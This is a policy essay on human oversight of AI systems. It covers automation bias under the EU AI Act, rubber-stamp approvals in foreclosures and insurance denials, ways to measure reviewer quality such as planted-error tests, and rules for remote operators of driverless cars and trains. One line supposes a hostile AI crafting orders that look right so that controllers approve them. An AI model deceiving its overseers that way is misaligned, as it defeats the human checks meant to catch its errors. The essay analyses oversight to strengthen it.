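For most high-risk systems, the Act requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not require a second reviewer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that authorities will find it easy to enforce.

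Part of the problem is that Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Psychologists link the bias to interface design, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, training and the working environment, which are mostly up to the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support should cover the bias too. That reading is sensible, but Article 26, which sets out that duty, doesn't mention the bias.

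Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet the duty just by printing a warning, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. An authority that agreed would still have to prove that the warning had failed.

A single bad approval proves very little, because the controller may have trusted the machine too much or may have read the order carefully and made an ordinary mistake. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and preferably an experiment. But re-enacting a workplace's decisions in an experiment would probably cost too much, and there is no accepted standard test. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that for now the only practical evidence is expert testimony, based on evidence such as the information given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. For example, an expert could use a log showing 600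 approvals at 48-second intervals.

The expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider tells the deployer that its system selects candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so women are selected at 75% of the men's rate. An overseer who approves this may be deferring to the machine, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate in so small a group doesn't show unfairness. The expert has to decide what was fair before calling the approval biased.

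This second problem should be smaller on a power grid. Engineers can often simulate a switching order afterwards to see whether it would have overloaded a line or endangered a repair crew. Several orders may be acceptable, but some are plainly wrong. An authority could also insert a few deliberately bad orders in a simulator and count how many the controllers catch. So the case against enforceable tests is weaker for infrastructure than for hiring, which is the subject of much of the legal discussion.

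The Act still has good reason to use flexible wording, because it covers exam marking, asylum claims, credit scores and water pressure. A two-minute minimum for every review would be far too short for an asylum claim and might be dangerously long for a gas leak. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures fixed in advance for every use would miss important context, and that research on the causes of automation bias and its remedies is unsettled. Pushing overseers to distrust AI can also lead them to reject correct outputs.

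They propose putting the detail into technical standards that refer to the latest research. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so expensive. The section on testing in the 2026 draft standard suggests that this reluctance may have lessened. The Act's flexibility is reasonable if somebody later writes specific rules for each sector, but much less so if the standard is as general as the law.

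### The three grid firms under the Act

The firm that relies on rubber-stamp approval appears to comply with Article 26, because its controller has training and authority. A regulator could argue that 48 seconds per order is not "necessary support", or that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that speed. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum review time, requires reasons for an approval or treats an override rate of zero as a warning sign. They require that oversight be possible and that the firm assign it to someone suitable, but they contain no separate test of whether that person exercised it.

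Outsiders would also know less about this firm than about many other deployers. Public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI must normally assess its impact on fundamental rights, describe their human oversight measures and notify the authority of the results. The Act exempts critical infrastructure systems from this requirement and from the right of affected people to an explanation of a decision. EU whistleblower law would protect the controller when reporting a breach. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly protects a controller whose bosses think the controller rejects too many orders.

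Article 82 gives authorities one broader power, which is to order corrective measures for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health or safety. If somebody noticed the danger, an authority could use this power against a dangerous approval process that met every formal requirement.

The firm with remote operators has less to worry about, because neither article requires overseers to be in a particular place. Moving the control room to another continent would make inspections harder but would not free the firm from its duties, since the Act applies to deployers outside the EU if people use the AI's output inside it. The stop procedure might also depend on the long-distance data link. An authority could question whether oversight is effective when that link is down, but neither article expressly requires a second stop button near the equipment.

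The firm with AI-directed workers could not present them as its overseers, because it would be hard to argue that six weeks of training that leaves out how power flows through a network gives them the necessary competence. But it could assign the oversight to one qualified engineer in an office. Neither article limits how many systems or substations one overseer can watch. Neither article requires a licence, so the firm would be the first to judge whether the engineer was competent.

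The workers would gain little. As their employer, the firm would have to tell them and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system at work, but not what any particular order was for. If the AI also monitors and evaluates their performance through the cameras, it may be high-risk for a second reason, under the Act's employment category. Somebody must then oversee that function as well, and it could be the same engineer.

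## How can the law tell real approval from a rubber stamp?

American law required a person to vouch for home foreclosures and medical insurance refusals long before anyone considered letting an AI run a power grid. In both fields, large companies had people sign off without properly checking the cases, and investigators later obtained figures on the practice.

### The foreclosure signers

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender that wanted to repossess a home had to go through a court. An employee would often swear in a written statement, called an affidavit, that the lender held the mortgage and the borrower was behind on payments. The employee generally had to affirm personal knowledge of the account. On paper, that is a stricter standard than "meaningful" or "effective".

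A signed affidavit does not prove that the signer checked it. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the US housing department's internal watchdog, the HUD Office of Inspector General, reports that a team leader at the mortgage company Ally testified to signing 400 affidavits a day without checking them. That is one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day without breaks. In another case, a JPMorgan Chase employee admitted having no personal knowledge of the documents but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to transcripts examined by the investigative news organisation ProPublica. The press called the practice robo-signing, although people did all of it by hand.

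*Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the HUD Office of Inspector General's separate report on one bank, has the best detail. Some signers admitted signing as many as 600 documents a day, the same workload as the controller's at the first invented grid firm. Most checked only that their own name was spelled correctly. The bank had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried only the authority to sign. One new vice president had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and at a bank counter. When signers said they couldn't cope, management shortened the deadline. A March 2008 email suggested setting aside 30 minutes a day for signing, which would allow 18 seconds each for 100 affidavits.

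One manager decided that she and her staff would read and verify every affidavit for two weeks, to show how many people the job really needed. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and ordered her to stop.

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with Wells Fargo, Ally, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies. It required people who signed sworn documents, including bankruptcy papers, to review reliable evidence and have personal knowledge of what they swore, and it required the companies to train them. These terms mostly restated the existing rule in more detail. Over two years ending in late 2013, JPMorgan Chase sent bankrupt borrowers about 50,000 notices signed by people who could not verify them. American Banker's *JPM to Pay $50M Settlement for Robo-Signing, Other Bankruptcy Fouls* reports that this cost the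 bank another $50.4 million.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that the company accepted for that illness. When the two didn't match, a doctor signed the refusal, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took only 10 seconds.

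One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At the average speed, that would take about 40 hours, or one working week. At five minutes a claim, it would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting biased and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment.

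The cost of human review matters for any law that requires a human. Former executives said that refusing a claim properly could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without argument. The requirement for a doctor protected patients, perhaps unintentionally, by making refusals expensive, and that protection disappeared once a signature took only a second. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

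California responded to this kind of practice in September 2024 by enacting SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may now decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). The act covers reviews before, during and after treatment, so Cigna's point about timing would be no defence.

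On its own, that rule would have changed little. Cigna's signers were doctors, and the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) explains that state law already left these refusals to licensed professionals. The useful part of the act is its requirement that the professional decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. A doctor who has never opened the file can't have done that. But the act sets no minimum time and no daily limit, so a doctor who opens each file for ten seconds could argue that they complied.

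Outsiders can't easily tell whether SB 1120 has worked. Insurers don't have to publish how long their doctors spend on each refusal, and the public knows about the 1.2 seconds only because reporters saw an internal spreadsheet. The act also leaves out many patients, because federal law largely exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules.

### Conscientious reviewers miss things too

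The robo-signers weren't trying to find errors. Recent experiments suggest that people who do try still miss a great many.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they had rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A reviewer's sincere statement that everything looked fine is therefore very weak evidence, and if a law relies on signed declarations of careful review, many of the false ones will be honest mistakes rather than lies.

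Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, did better but were still misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 of these doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

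Reviewers catch some types of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The reviewers caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. The chance of a bonus made no real difference. Reviewers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer. This is a problem for any law that makes people justify a refusal but lets them approve with one click.

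Some groups resist bad advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* found that members of the public followed an AI's incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, while cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. This gap can't be attributed to training alone, because cadets differ from the public in too many other ways.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

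The American scholar Ben Green made the best-known case against these laws before any of those results came out. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms in the way the policies expect. He argued that the policies then do harm, because having a human in the process makes a faulty system look acceptable. They also let the agency that bought the system and the company that sold it blame whoever was on duty. Green wanted agencies to show that using an algorithm was appropriate, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decided whether to accept the algorithm.

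Cigna fits the argument well. The letters that patients received had a doctor's name at the bottom. Patients would have been more likely to challenge a letter saying that a computer had found a mismatch.

Most later writers have accepted Green's diagnosis and tried to design oversight that allows for it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argued that institutions should expect overseers to fail and plan for it, as democracies do with officials. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out a few real warnings from a lot of noise. The warning signs have to be visible, and the person has to be able to notice them and then judge correctly how serious they are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds conditions that an employer controls, such as training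 on cases where the machine is known to be wrong and no career penalty for people whose overrides slow the work down.

These replies succeed only if somebody measures the result. Green's objection is very strong against a law that requires only that a person be involved, but much weaker against one that requires evidence that the person catches errors, which is close to what Green proposed.

The objection also only partly applies to critical infrastructure. Green asked whether a human improves decisions. People who want humans on the power grid as a check on AI would accept a controller who usually adds nothing, as long as that controller would notice and refuse when something was seriously wrong. But a controller who has approved everything for three years is poorly prepared to do that.

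### Time per decision

Review time is the easiest number to collect of those a statute could use, and American regulators already treat it as evidence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued a Georgia law firm that filed debt claims in bulk, alleging that lawyers signed them without "meaningful involvement". One lawyer had signed more than 130,000 claims in two years. Over 250 eight-hour working days a year, that is more than 260 a day, or less than two minutes each. The firm's owners agreed to an order that included a $3.1 million penalty. insideARM reported that the agency found lawyers at another firm sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case before suing.

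The first grid firm's controller now has 48 seconds for each order. A law that required two minutes would limit the controller to 240 orders a shift.

But the average can mislead in both directions. Suppose the controller spends 10 seconds on each of 540 routine orders and six and a half minutes on each of the other 60. The average is still 48 seconds, but this may be excellent work, because a good controller knows which orders are dangerous. A flat two-minute minimum would forbid it. Another controller could meet that minimum by leaving each screen open for two minutes, yet approve everything at a glance.

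The experiments don't support using time as a measure of review quality. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers took 55 seconds on average whether their answer was right or wrong, although those who spent longest on the whole job did somewhat better. Counting clicks would be an even worse measure. The programmers who caught faults spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading.

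A very short review time is therefore good evidence that nobody really reviewed the case, but a longer time is poor evidence that somebody did. Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A statute could set a minimum time for each class of decision, low enough that only an absurdly fast review would fall below it, and presume that no approval took place in those cases unless the firm proved otherwise. This rule would have covered Cigna's reviews, but it might not have covered the debt lawyer's.

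### Override rate

An override rate of zero is sometimes strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but a careful controller can also have one. If the grid AI is right 999 times in 1,000, it makes an average of 0.6 mistakes in a shift of 600 orders, and even a perfect controller would reject nothing in about 55% of shifts.

One such shift a day adds up to 219,000 orders a year. At one error per thousand orders, about 219 of those would be bad, and a controller who rejected none would have approved them all. If the AI is wrong only once in a million orders, a bad order turns up about every four and a half years, so even a perfect controller would reject nothing in most years. The override rate therefore means very little until somebody knows the error rate, and the firm can't learn the error rate from a controller who approves everything.

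A required minimum rejection rate would be a bad idea, because a controller could meet it by rejecting orders at random, which would catch almost no bad orders. If the law demanded a rate of 1%, the controller would have to reject six orders a shift, and on average more than five of those would be fine.

High override rates don't prove much about the quality of decisions either. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendations 70% of the time, so they weren't simply rubber-stamping them. But it also reports a 2025 finding that only some judges did better than the algorithm they were overruling. For the rest, overruling it may have made the decisions worse.

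The law should use an override rate to decide when to investigate further. If a controller approves 50,000 orders in a row, the firm could be required to pay an outside engineer to recheck a random sample. Finding no mistakes in 2,000 rechecked orders would suggest that the controller had little reason to override any, while finding four would count against the controller for having approved them.

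### Planted errors

A more direct method is to test controllers with deliberately bad orders, both in a simulator and mixed in with real orders. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to the scans of real bags.

A rubber-stamper misses every planted error. A reviewer who catches half of them has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of missing all five in a test of five orders. Missing all five is therefore strong evidence that a controller catches fewer than half.

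A standard higher than "better than half" requires a longer test. Suppose the law requires a controller to catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors. Someone who catches 90% of errors on average will pass about 96% of the time, while someone who catches half will pass about once in 170 attempts. Over a month of 20 shifts, the 20 planted errors would be mixed in with 12,000 real orders, so they would add very little work.

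Planted errors may also make reviewers better, because people overlook things they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people sorting pictures of blood cells. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, the average participant missed 51% of the cancerous cells. In a second experiment, 290 people sorted practice pictures mixed in with unmarked ones, and a fifth of the unmarked pictures were cancerous. Participants missed fewer of these when half of the practice pictures were cancerous than when a fifth were, but they also raised more false alarms. The participants were labelling images rather than checking an AI's work, but a controller watching for one bad order in 1,000 faces the same problem with much rarer errors.

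The boost may wear off quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this is weak evidence at best, but it suggests that a few planted errors every week would work better than an annual exam.

A firm can easily cheat on such a test by choosing which errors to plant. If it plants swapped digits, its controllers will score well, but they may still miss most orders that are wrong for reasons only an electrical engineer would see. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the same reviewers would have passed one kind of test and failed the other. Someone independent therefore has to write the errors, and the software has to keep any planted order the controller approves from reaching a real switch.

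Planted errors show whether a controller notices mistakes, but not whether the controller would notice an order that a hostile AI had designed to look right.

Even so, the catch rate is the best of these numbers to use in a legal definition. A statute could say that a person counts as the approver only while their catch rate stays above a set level. Approvals by anyone else would be void, whatever their job title, so Wells Fargo's vice presidents would soon have lost their power to approve documents.

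### Who did the engineering?

Review time, override rates and planted errors are all ways to assess someone who only checks the work at the end. The test in American engineering law is instead who was in charge of the work from the beginning.

A licensed engineer who seals a plan is answerable for it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying publishes a model law for states to copy, which requires "responsible charge", defined as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Engineers may not seal plans that someone else prepared outside their control, a practice the profession calls plan stamping, and they can lose their licence for it.

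In its position statement on responsible charge, the National Society of Professional Engineers excludes engineers who review finished drawings but took no part in developing the design, however careful their review. By that standard, the licensed engineer in the first version of California's SB 1011, who would have reviewed and approved whatever the AI produced, might not have been in responsible charge.

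In 2024, the society's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who had used AI drafting software to produce design documents and given them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the software itself. It left open how much of a design an AI can generate before a thorough final review is no longer enough.

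Florida's rule on taking over another engineer's sealed plans suggests one possible test. The new engineer must be able to produce evidence of having recreated all the original work. An engineer reviewing an AI's design for a substation could do this, though slowly, but someone approving 600 switching orders a shift could not realistically do it.

A grid law could instead attach responsible charge to a switching plan that covers many orders. Suppose the controller draws up ten plans a shift, decides what each is for and what it must never disconnect, and lets the AI fill in about 60 orders under each. The controller then has 48 minutes per plan instead of 48 seconds per order. An examiner could pick any plan and ask why the controller chose it over the alternatives, a question that someone who had only pressed "Issue" could not answer. A good plan could still contain a bad order, so the software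 enforcing the plan's limits would have to be separate from the AI.

Under responsible charge, engineers also can't excuse their approval of unchecked work by saying that the work was someone else's job. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed the way the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a crucial connection, and the engineers had approved the drawings without working out whether it would hold. They argued that the connection was the fabricator's responsibility, but Missouri revoked their licences and an appeal court upheld the decision. Blaming an AI for the connection would presumably fail as a defence too.

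The rule often does not apply to companies' in-house engineering, because many American states exempt that work from their licensing laws. California's exemption explicitly includes public utilities, but it does not extend to civil engineering. Massachusetts had a similar exemption in September 2018, when excess pressure in gas pipes caused fires and explosions in three communities north of Boston and killed one person. No licensed engineer had sealed the gas company's plans for the pipe replacement that led to the accident, and the law had not required a seal. Federal investigators recommended ending such exemptions, and Massachusetts ended its own for gas work by the end of the year.

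## Can the operator be somewhere else, or in another country?

A law can require an engineer to direct the work, or a controller to catch planted errors, without restricting where either of them works. The GDPR and the EU AI Act set no such restriction for reviewers and overseers. Lawmakers have had to think harder about distance for driverless cars, because the cars fail to handle situations often enough that the companies running them employ people in offices to help.

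### What the people in the office do

In February 2026, US senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) 14 questions about their remote workers. According to his office's resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a remote worker gives a car guidance, an approval or a clarification when it meets a situation it can't handle or can't determine how to proceed. The car's software generally keeps control of the steering, brakes and accelerator, but Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car themselves, at up to 10 miles per hour.

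All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene. That figure would show how much the cars depend on human help. A company could probably keep most of its fleet running through a strike by its remote staff if each car requests help once a month, but not if each car requests it every ten minutes.

Waymo's staffing indirectly suggests how closely its remote assistants can watch each car. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless cars, reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. That is about 43 cars each, or fewer if many are parked. The analysis also cites research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person supervises automated vehicles best when watching about five, and can briefly cope with up to nine.

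So Waymo's assistants can't really be watching the cars continuously. They mainly answer requests from the software, which means the software usually determines when a human gets involved. It may never request help if it assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

Half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are overseas, and the company told a Senate hearing that it has staff in the Philippines. Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold a local driving licence but not a US one. None of the other six companies uses overseas assistants, and their assistants all hold US licences, apart from a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

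Signals between a Waymo car and a remote assistant take an average of 150 milliseconds one way when the assistant is in the United States and 250 milliseconds when the assistant is overseas. If the delay is the same in both directions, a picture from the car and the reply to it spend a total of 0.3 seconds in transit with a US assistant and 0.5 seconds with an overseas one. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and 6.7 metres in 0.5 seconds.

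But distance is only part of the delay. Nuro has no overseas staff, yet it reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to assistant and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility had one of the fastest averages, but its worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, and Tesla's omission matters more because its staff, unlike the others', drive the cars remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a dangerous level for remote advice.

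### Advice that a car can refuse

Waymo argues that its assistants advise and never drive. It told Congress that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the same bill. Waymo also told Markey that its driving system can reject their suggestions. The other companies gave similar assurances. Zoox said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

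This is a decent argument. If the car keeps checking its surroundings and follows only safe advice, a slow or badly informed assistant should delay the car but not get anyone killed. An extra tenth of a second each way also matters very little when the car is stopped and the assistant needs several seconds to think.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection contributed, but answers neither question.

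One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does expose a weakness in the defence. Software can reject bad advice only if it can detect that the advice is bad, and a car may request help because its software can't make that judgement.

The distinction between driving a car remotely and advising it matters less than it seems if the goal is to let people stop an AI by refusing to cooperate. A remote driver operates the vehicle, but a remote assistant also makes a decision whenever the car waits for an answer, and a wrong answer can send the car somewhere it shouldn't go.

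### How California's location rule shrank

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They require remote drivers and remote assistants to have training and a valid driving licence. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies can run remote driving and assistance from outside the United States.

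State senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, sponsored by the trade union SEIU California, would originally have stopped that. The April version applied a location rule to remote drivers, remote assistants and the technicians who go out to stranded cars. It also required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three driverless passenger vehicles. If that ratio had applied to Waymo's whole fleet, with every car in service, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

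By June the ratio was one to five. The Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended deleting the ratio and dropping the requirement that remote assistants hold a California licence, reasoning that they do none of the driving. The final version of the bill kept the location rule only for remote drivers. It passed the Assembly by 65 votes to 11 and the Senate by 28 to 7, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists it as Chapter 1021 of that year's statutes.

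| | April 2026 version | Enacted law, from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | In the US, with a California licence | In the US, with a licence valid for driving in California |
| Remote assistant | In the US, with a California licence | No location rule |
| Incident technician | In the US, with a California licence, and at the scene within 10 minutes | Company must dispatch one immediately; DMV to write guidelines on arrival times |
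| Remote staff per passenger vehicle | At least one to three | No ratio |
| Stated penalty for breaking the location rule | $5,000 per violation | None |

Removing technicians from the location rule made no practical difference, since they have to be at the car anyway. But the assistants, who were also removed, were the only workers any of the seven companies had told Markey they employed abroad. Judging by those answers, the narrowed rule would not have required any remote worker to move.

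The rule could still stop companies from sending remote driving jobs overseas later, which is a reasonable aim. But the legislature seems to have intended more than that. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), still contains a finding that people "remotely controlling or providing remote input" to these vehicles must be in the United States, because of the risk of longer delays. An assistant who tells a car how to get round a fallen tree is providing remote input, so the finding covers that assistant even though the rule does not.

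### Who is a remote driver?

Section 38754 of the state's Vehicle Code requires a remote driver to be "located within the United States" and to hold an appropriate licence, but it doesn't define "remote driver".

Section 38800 of the same act defines a remote driver as a person outside the driver's seat who "performs real-time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task fallback". The definition mentions braking, steering, acceleration and shifting gear. A remote assistant is someone "able to provide information or advice to an autonomous vehicle" so that it can continue its trip, or to alert it that it needs to stop safely. The assistant must also be able to give the vehicle "revised goals or tasks". The definition of a remote assistant excludes remote driving.

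But section 38800's definitions apply only "for purposes of this chapter", meaning Chapter 3 of that part of the code, and section 38754 is outside Chapter 3. The legislature therefore defined a remote driver but, probably by accident, did not apply the definition to the one section that governs where a remote driver must be.

The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of its regulations, contains another definition, under which a remote driver performs the dynamic driving task, its fallback, or both. The dynamic driving task is the second-by-second work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The fallback is the response when a system seriously fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. This definition applies to the regulations, not to section 38754.

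The difference could matter if, for example, someone in Manila steers a working driverless car across Los Angeles to deliver it to a customer. Nothing has failed, so arguably this person isn't performing a fallback and isn't a remote driver under section 38800, though they clearly are one under the DMV's definition. I expect a court would also count them as a remote driver under section 38754, because the ordinary meaning of the term covers anyone who drives remotely. A company could still cite the definition in section 38800 to argue otherwise.

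Waymo's assistants fall outside both definitions. The California DMV also excludes choosing destinations and waypoints from the driving task, so a person could decide everywhere a car goes without becoming its driver. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency changed both definitions to match an engineering standard, SAE J3016, after the industry complained that the draft did not fit it. The standard may well describe the engineering accurately, but its purpose was to classify driving systems, so it did not need to settle which workers a government should have authority over.

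California law also provides for another remote role, with more power over the cars. Since July 2026, companies running driverless cars have had to keep an emergency telephone line on which a "remote human operator" answers within 30 seconds. This operator must be aware of what the cars are doing and be able to immobilise them. That section does not require the operator to be in the United States, as the person who steers a car at walking pace must be. The person who can stop a car in San Francisco for the fire brigade may therefore be in another country.

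The licence requirement is loose as well. The Assembly committee recommended a licence "issued in the United States", but the act requires one "valid for operation in California". The DMV has already accepted foreign licences under its own rule. A remote driver in Texas with a Philippine licence might therefore qualify, depending on how the courts or the DMV read "valid".

### What happens to a company that breaks the rule?

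The April version set a penalty of $5,000 for each breach of the location rule. The enacted version lets cities and counties seek up to $5,000 when a company fails to dispatch a technician, and up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. Neither penalty depends on which country a remote driver works from.

California's Vehicle Code generally treats a breach of its provisions as an infraction, a minor offence with a small fine. The act says that violations are not crimes, but its wording limits that statement to Chapter 3, so a breach of section 38754 may be an infraction. However, the official summary of the bill suggests that none of these breaches is a crime. Any fine could also be hard to collect, because section 38754 places the duty on the remote driver, who would be outside the country, rather than on the company.

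The DMV probably has the only threat that would worry a company. Under its April regulations, it can suspend a permit, reduce a fleet, limit the fleet's hours or area, or require a person in the car. It applies its training and licensing rules for remote staff to vehicles in commercial service as well as test vehicles. Companies care a great deal about their permits, so a rule on where remote staff can be located may work without its own fine if the DMV chooses to enforce it.

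### The case against the rule

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in its comment *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that the bill's requirements were rigid and departed from performance-based rules, which set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. It also argued that drivers and assistants do different jobs and should not have the same requirements.

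The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted the legislature to wait and see how the DMV's new rules worked, including the 30-second limit for answering emergency calls. The Assembly committee agreed about staffing ratios, pointing out that a ratio based on today's cars would soon be out of date as the technology improves. Bogg and Birrell's result is also a poor basis for deciding how many assistants Waymo needs, because they studied people who watch vehicles continuously, which is a different job from answering a car's queries.

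The committee also raised a constitutional problem. A California licence requires residence in the state, so the earlier version would have kept Americans in other states out of these jobs, and the US Supreme Court has been sceptical of such state laws. Requiring only that the operator be somewhere in the United States avoids that objection. Congress could still override the whole law. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April that a pending federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would displace state rules on driverless vehicles, but thought it speculative whether Congress would pass it.

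SEIU argued that because driverless cars replace human drivers in the United States, the new jobs that come with them should be there too. The committee did not adopt this argument, which would be a strange basis for a safety law because it concerns jobs rather than how well the cars drive. SEIU was at least honest about its reason. A delay limit would not keep those jobs in the United States.

### The railway rule

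American railways have had a much broader location rule for over twenty years. Train dispatchers control which trains may enter which stretches of track, often from large centres hundreds of miles away, so they are remote operators in the ordinary sense.

The Federal Railroad Administration's interim rule, *U.S. Locational Requirement for Dispatching of U.S. Rail Operations* (2001), required all dispatching of trains in the United States to take place in the country, with three minor exceptions. It took effect in January 2002. The agency then collected comments on whether to allow dispatching from abroad, and issued a permanent rule under the same title in December 2002.

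The regulator worried more about its own reach than about delay, since a dispatcher in Montreal is closer to New York than one in Texas is. American limits on working hours and drug and alcohol tests did not automatically cover dispatchers in other countries, and the regulator's inspectors could not enter a foreign control centre at will. The regulator also worried about security, a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

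The railway rule covers the kind of worker that California's rule excludes. It builds on the federal law on railway working hours, which treats people as dispatchers if they send, receive or deliver orders affecting train movements. The engineer in the cab controls the train, and the dispatcher gives permission to proceed. If Congress had used California's approach when it first limited dispatchers' hours in 1907, a railway could have avoided the limits by saying that its dispatchers only advise.

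Several companies can be responsible for a breach. The table of contents of *United States Locational Requirement for Dispatching of United States Rail Operations* (CustomsMobile's copy, checked in July 2026) lists three prohibitions. One covers dispatching from abroad, another covers running a train dispatched from abroad, and the third applies to the owner of the track. A railway that hires a contractor abroad to dispatch its trains therefore still breaches the rule by running them.

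The exceptions are narrow. One covers what the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) calls "fringe border dispatching", where a railway employee in Canada or Mexico controls American track immediately next to the border. Others cover emergencies and a few lines that dispatchers in Canada already controlled. A railway can also apply for a waiver. These exceptions deal with problems such as a border crossing where two dispatchers would be more dangerous than one, and do not let a railway move its whole control centre overseas.

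The rule has caused little trouble since. *Administrative Updates to the United States Locational Requirement for Dispatching*, a notice from the American public transport association APTA, describes later changes such as replacing invalid addresses and correcting a reference to a nonexistent paragraph.

The rule's survival shows that an industry can operate under a location requirement for remote operators, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule prevented accidents. Most American railways already had their dispatchers in the United States in 2001, so there was never a large group of foreign dispatchers to compare them with. This also made the rule cheap to follow. A similar rule would cost Waymo more, because it has already moved half its assistants abroad.

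### British roads and ships at sea

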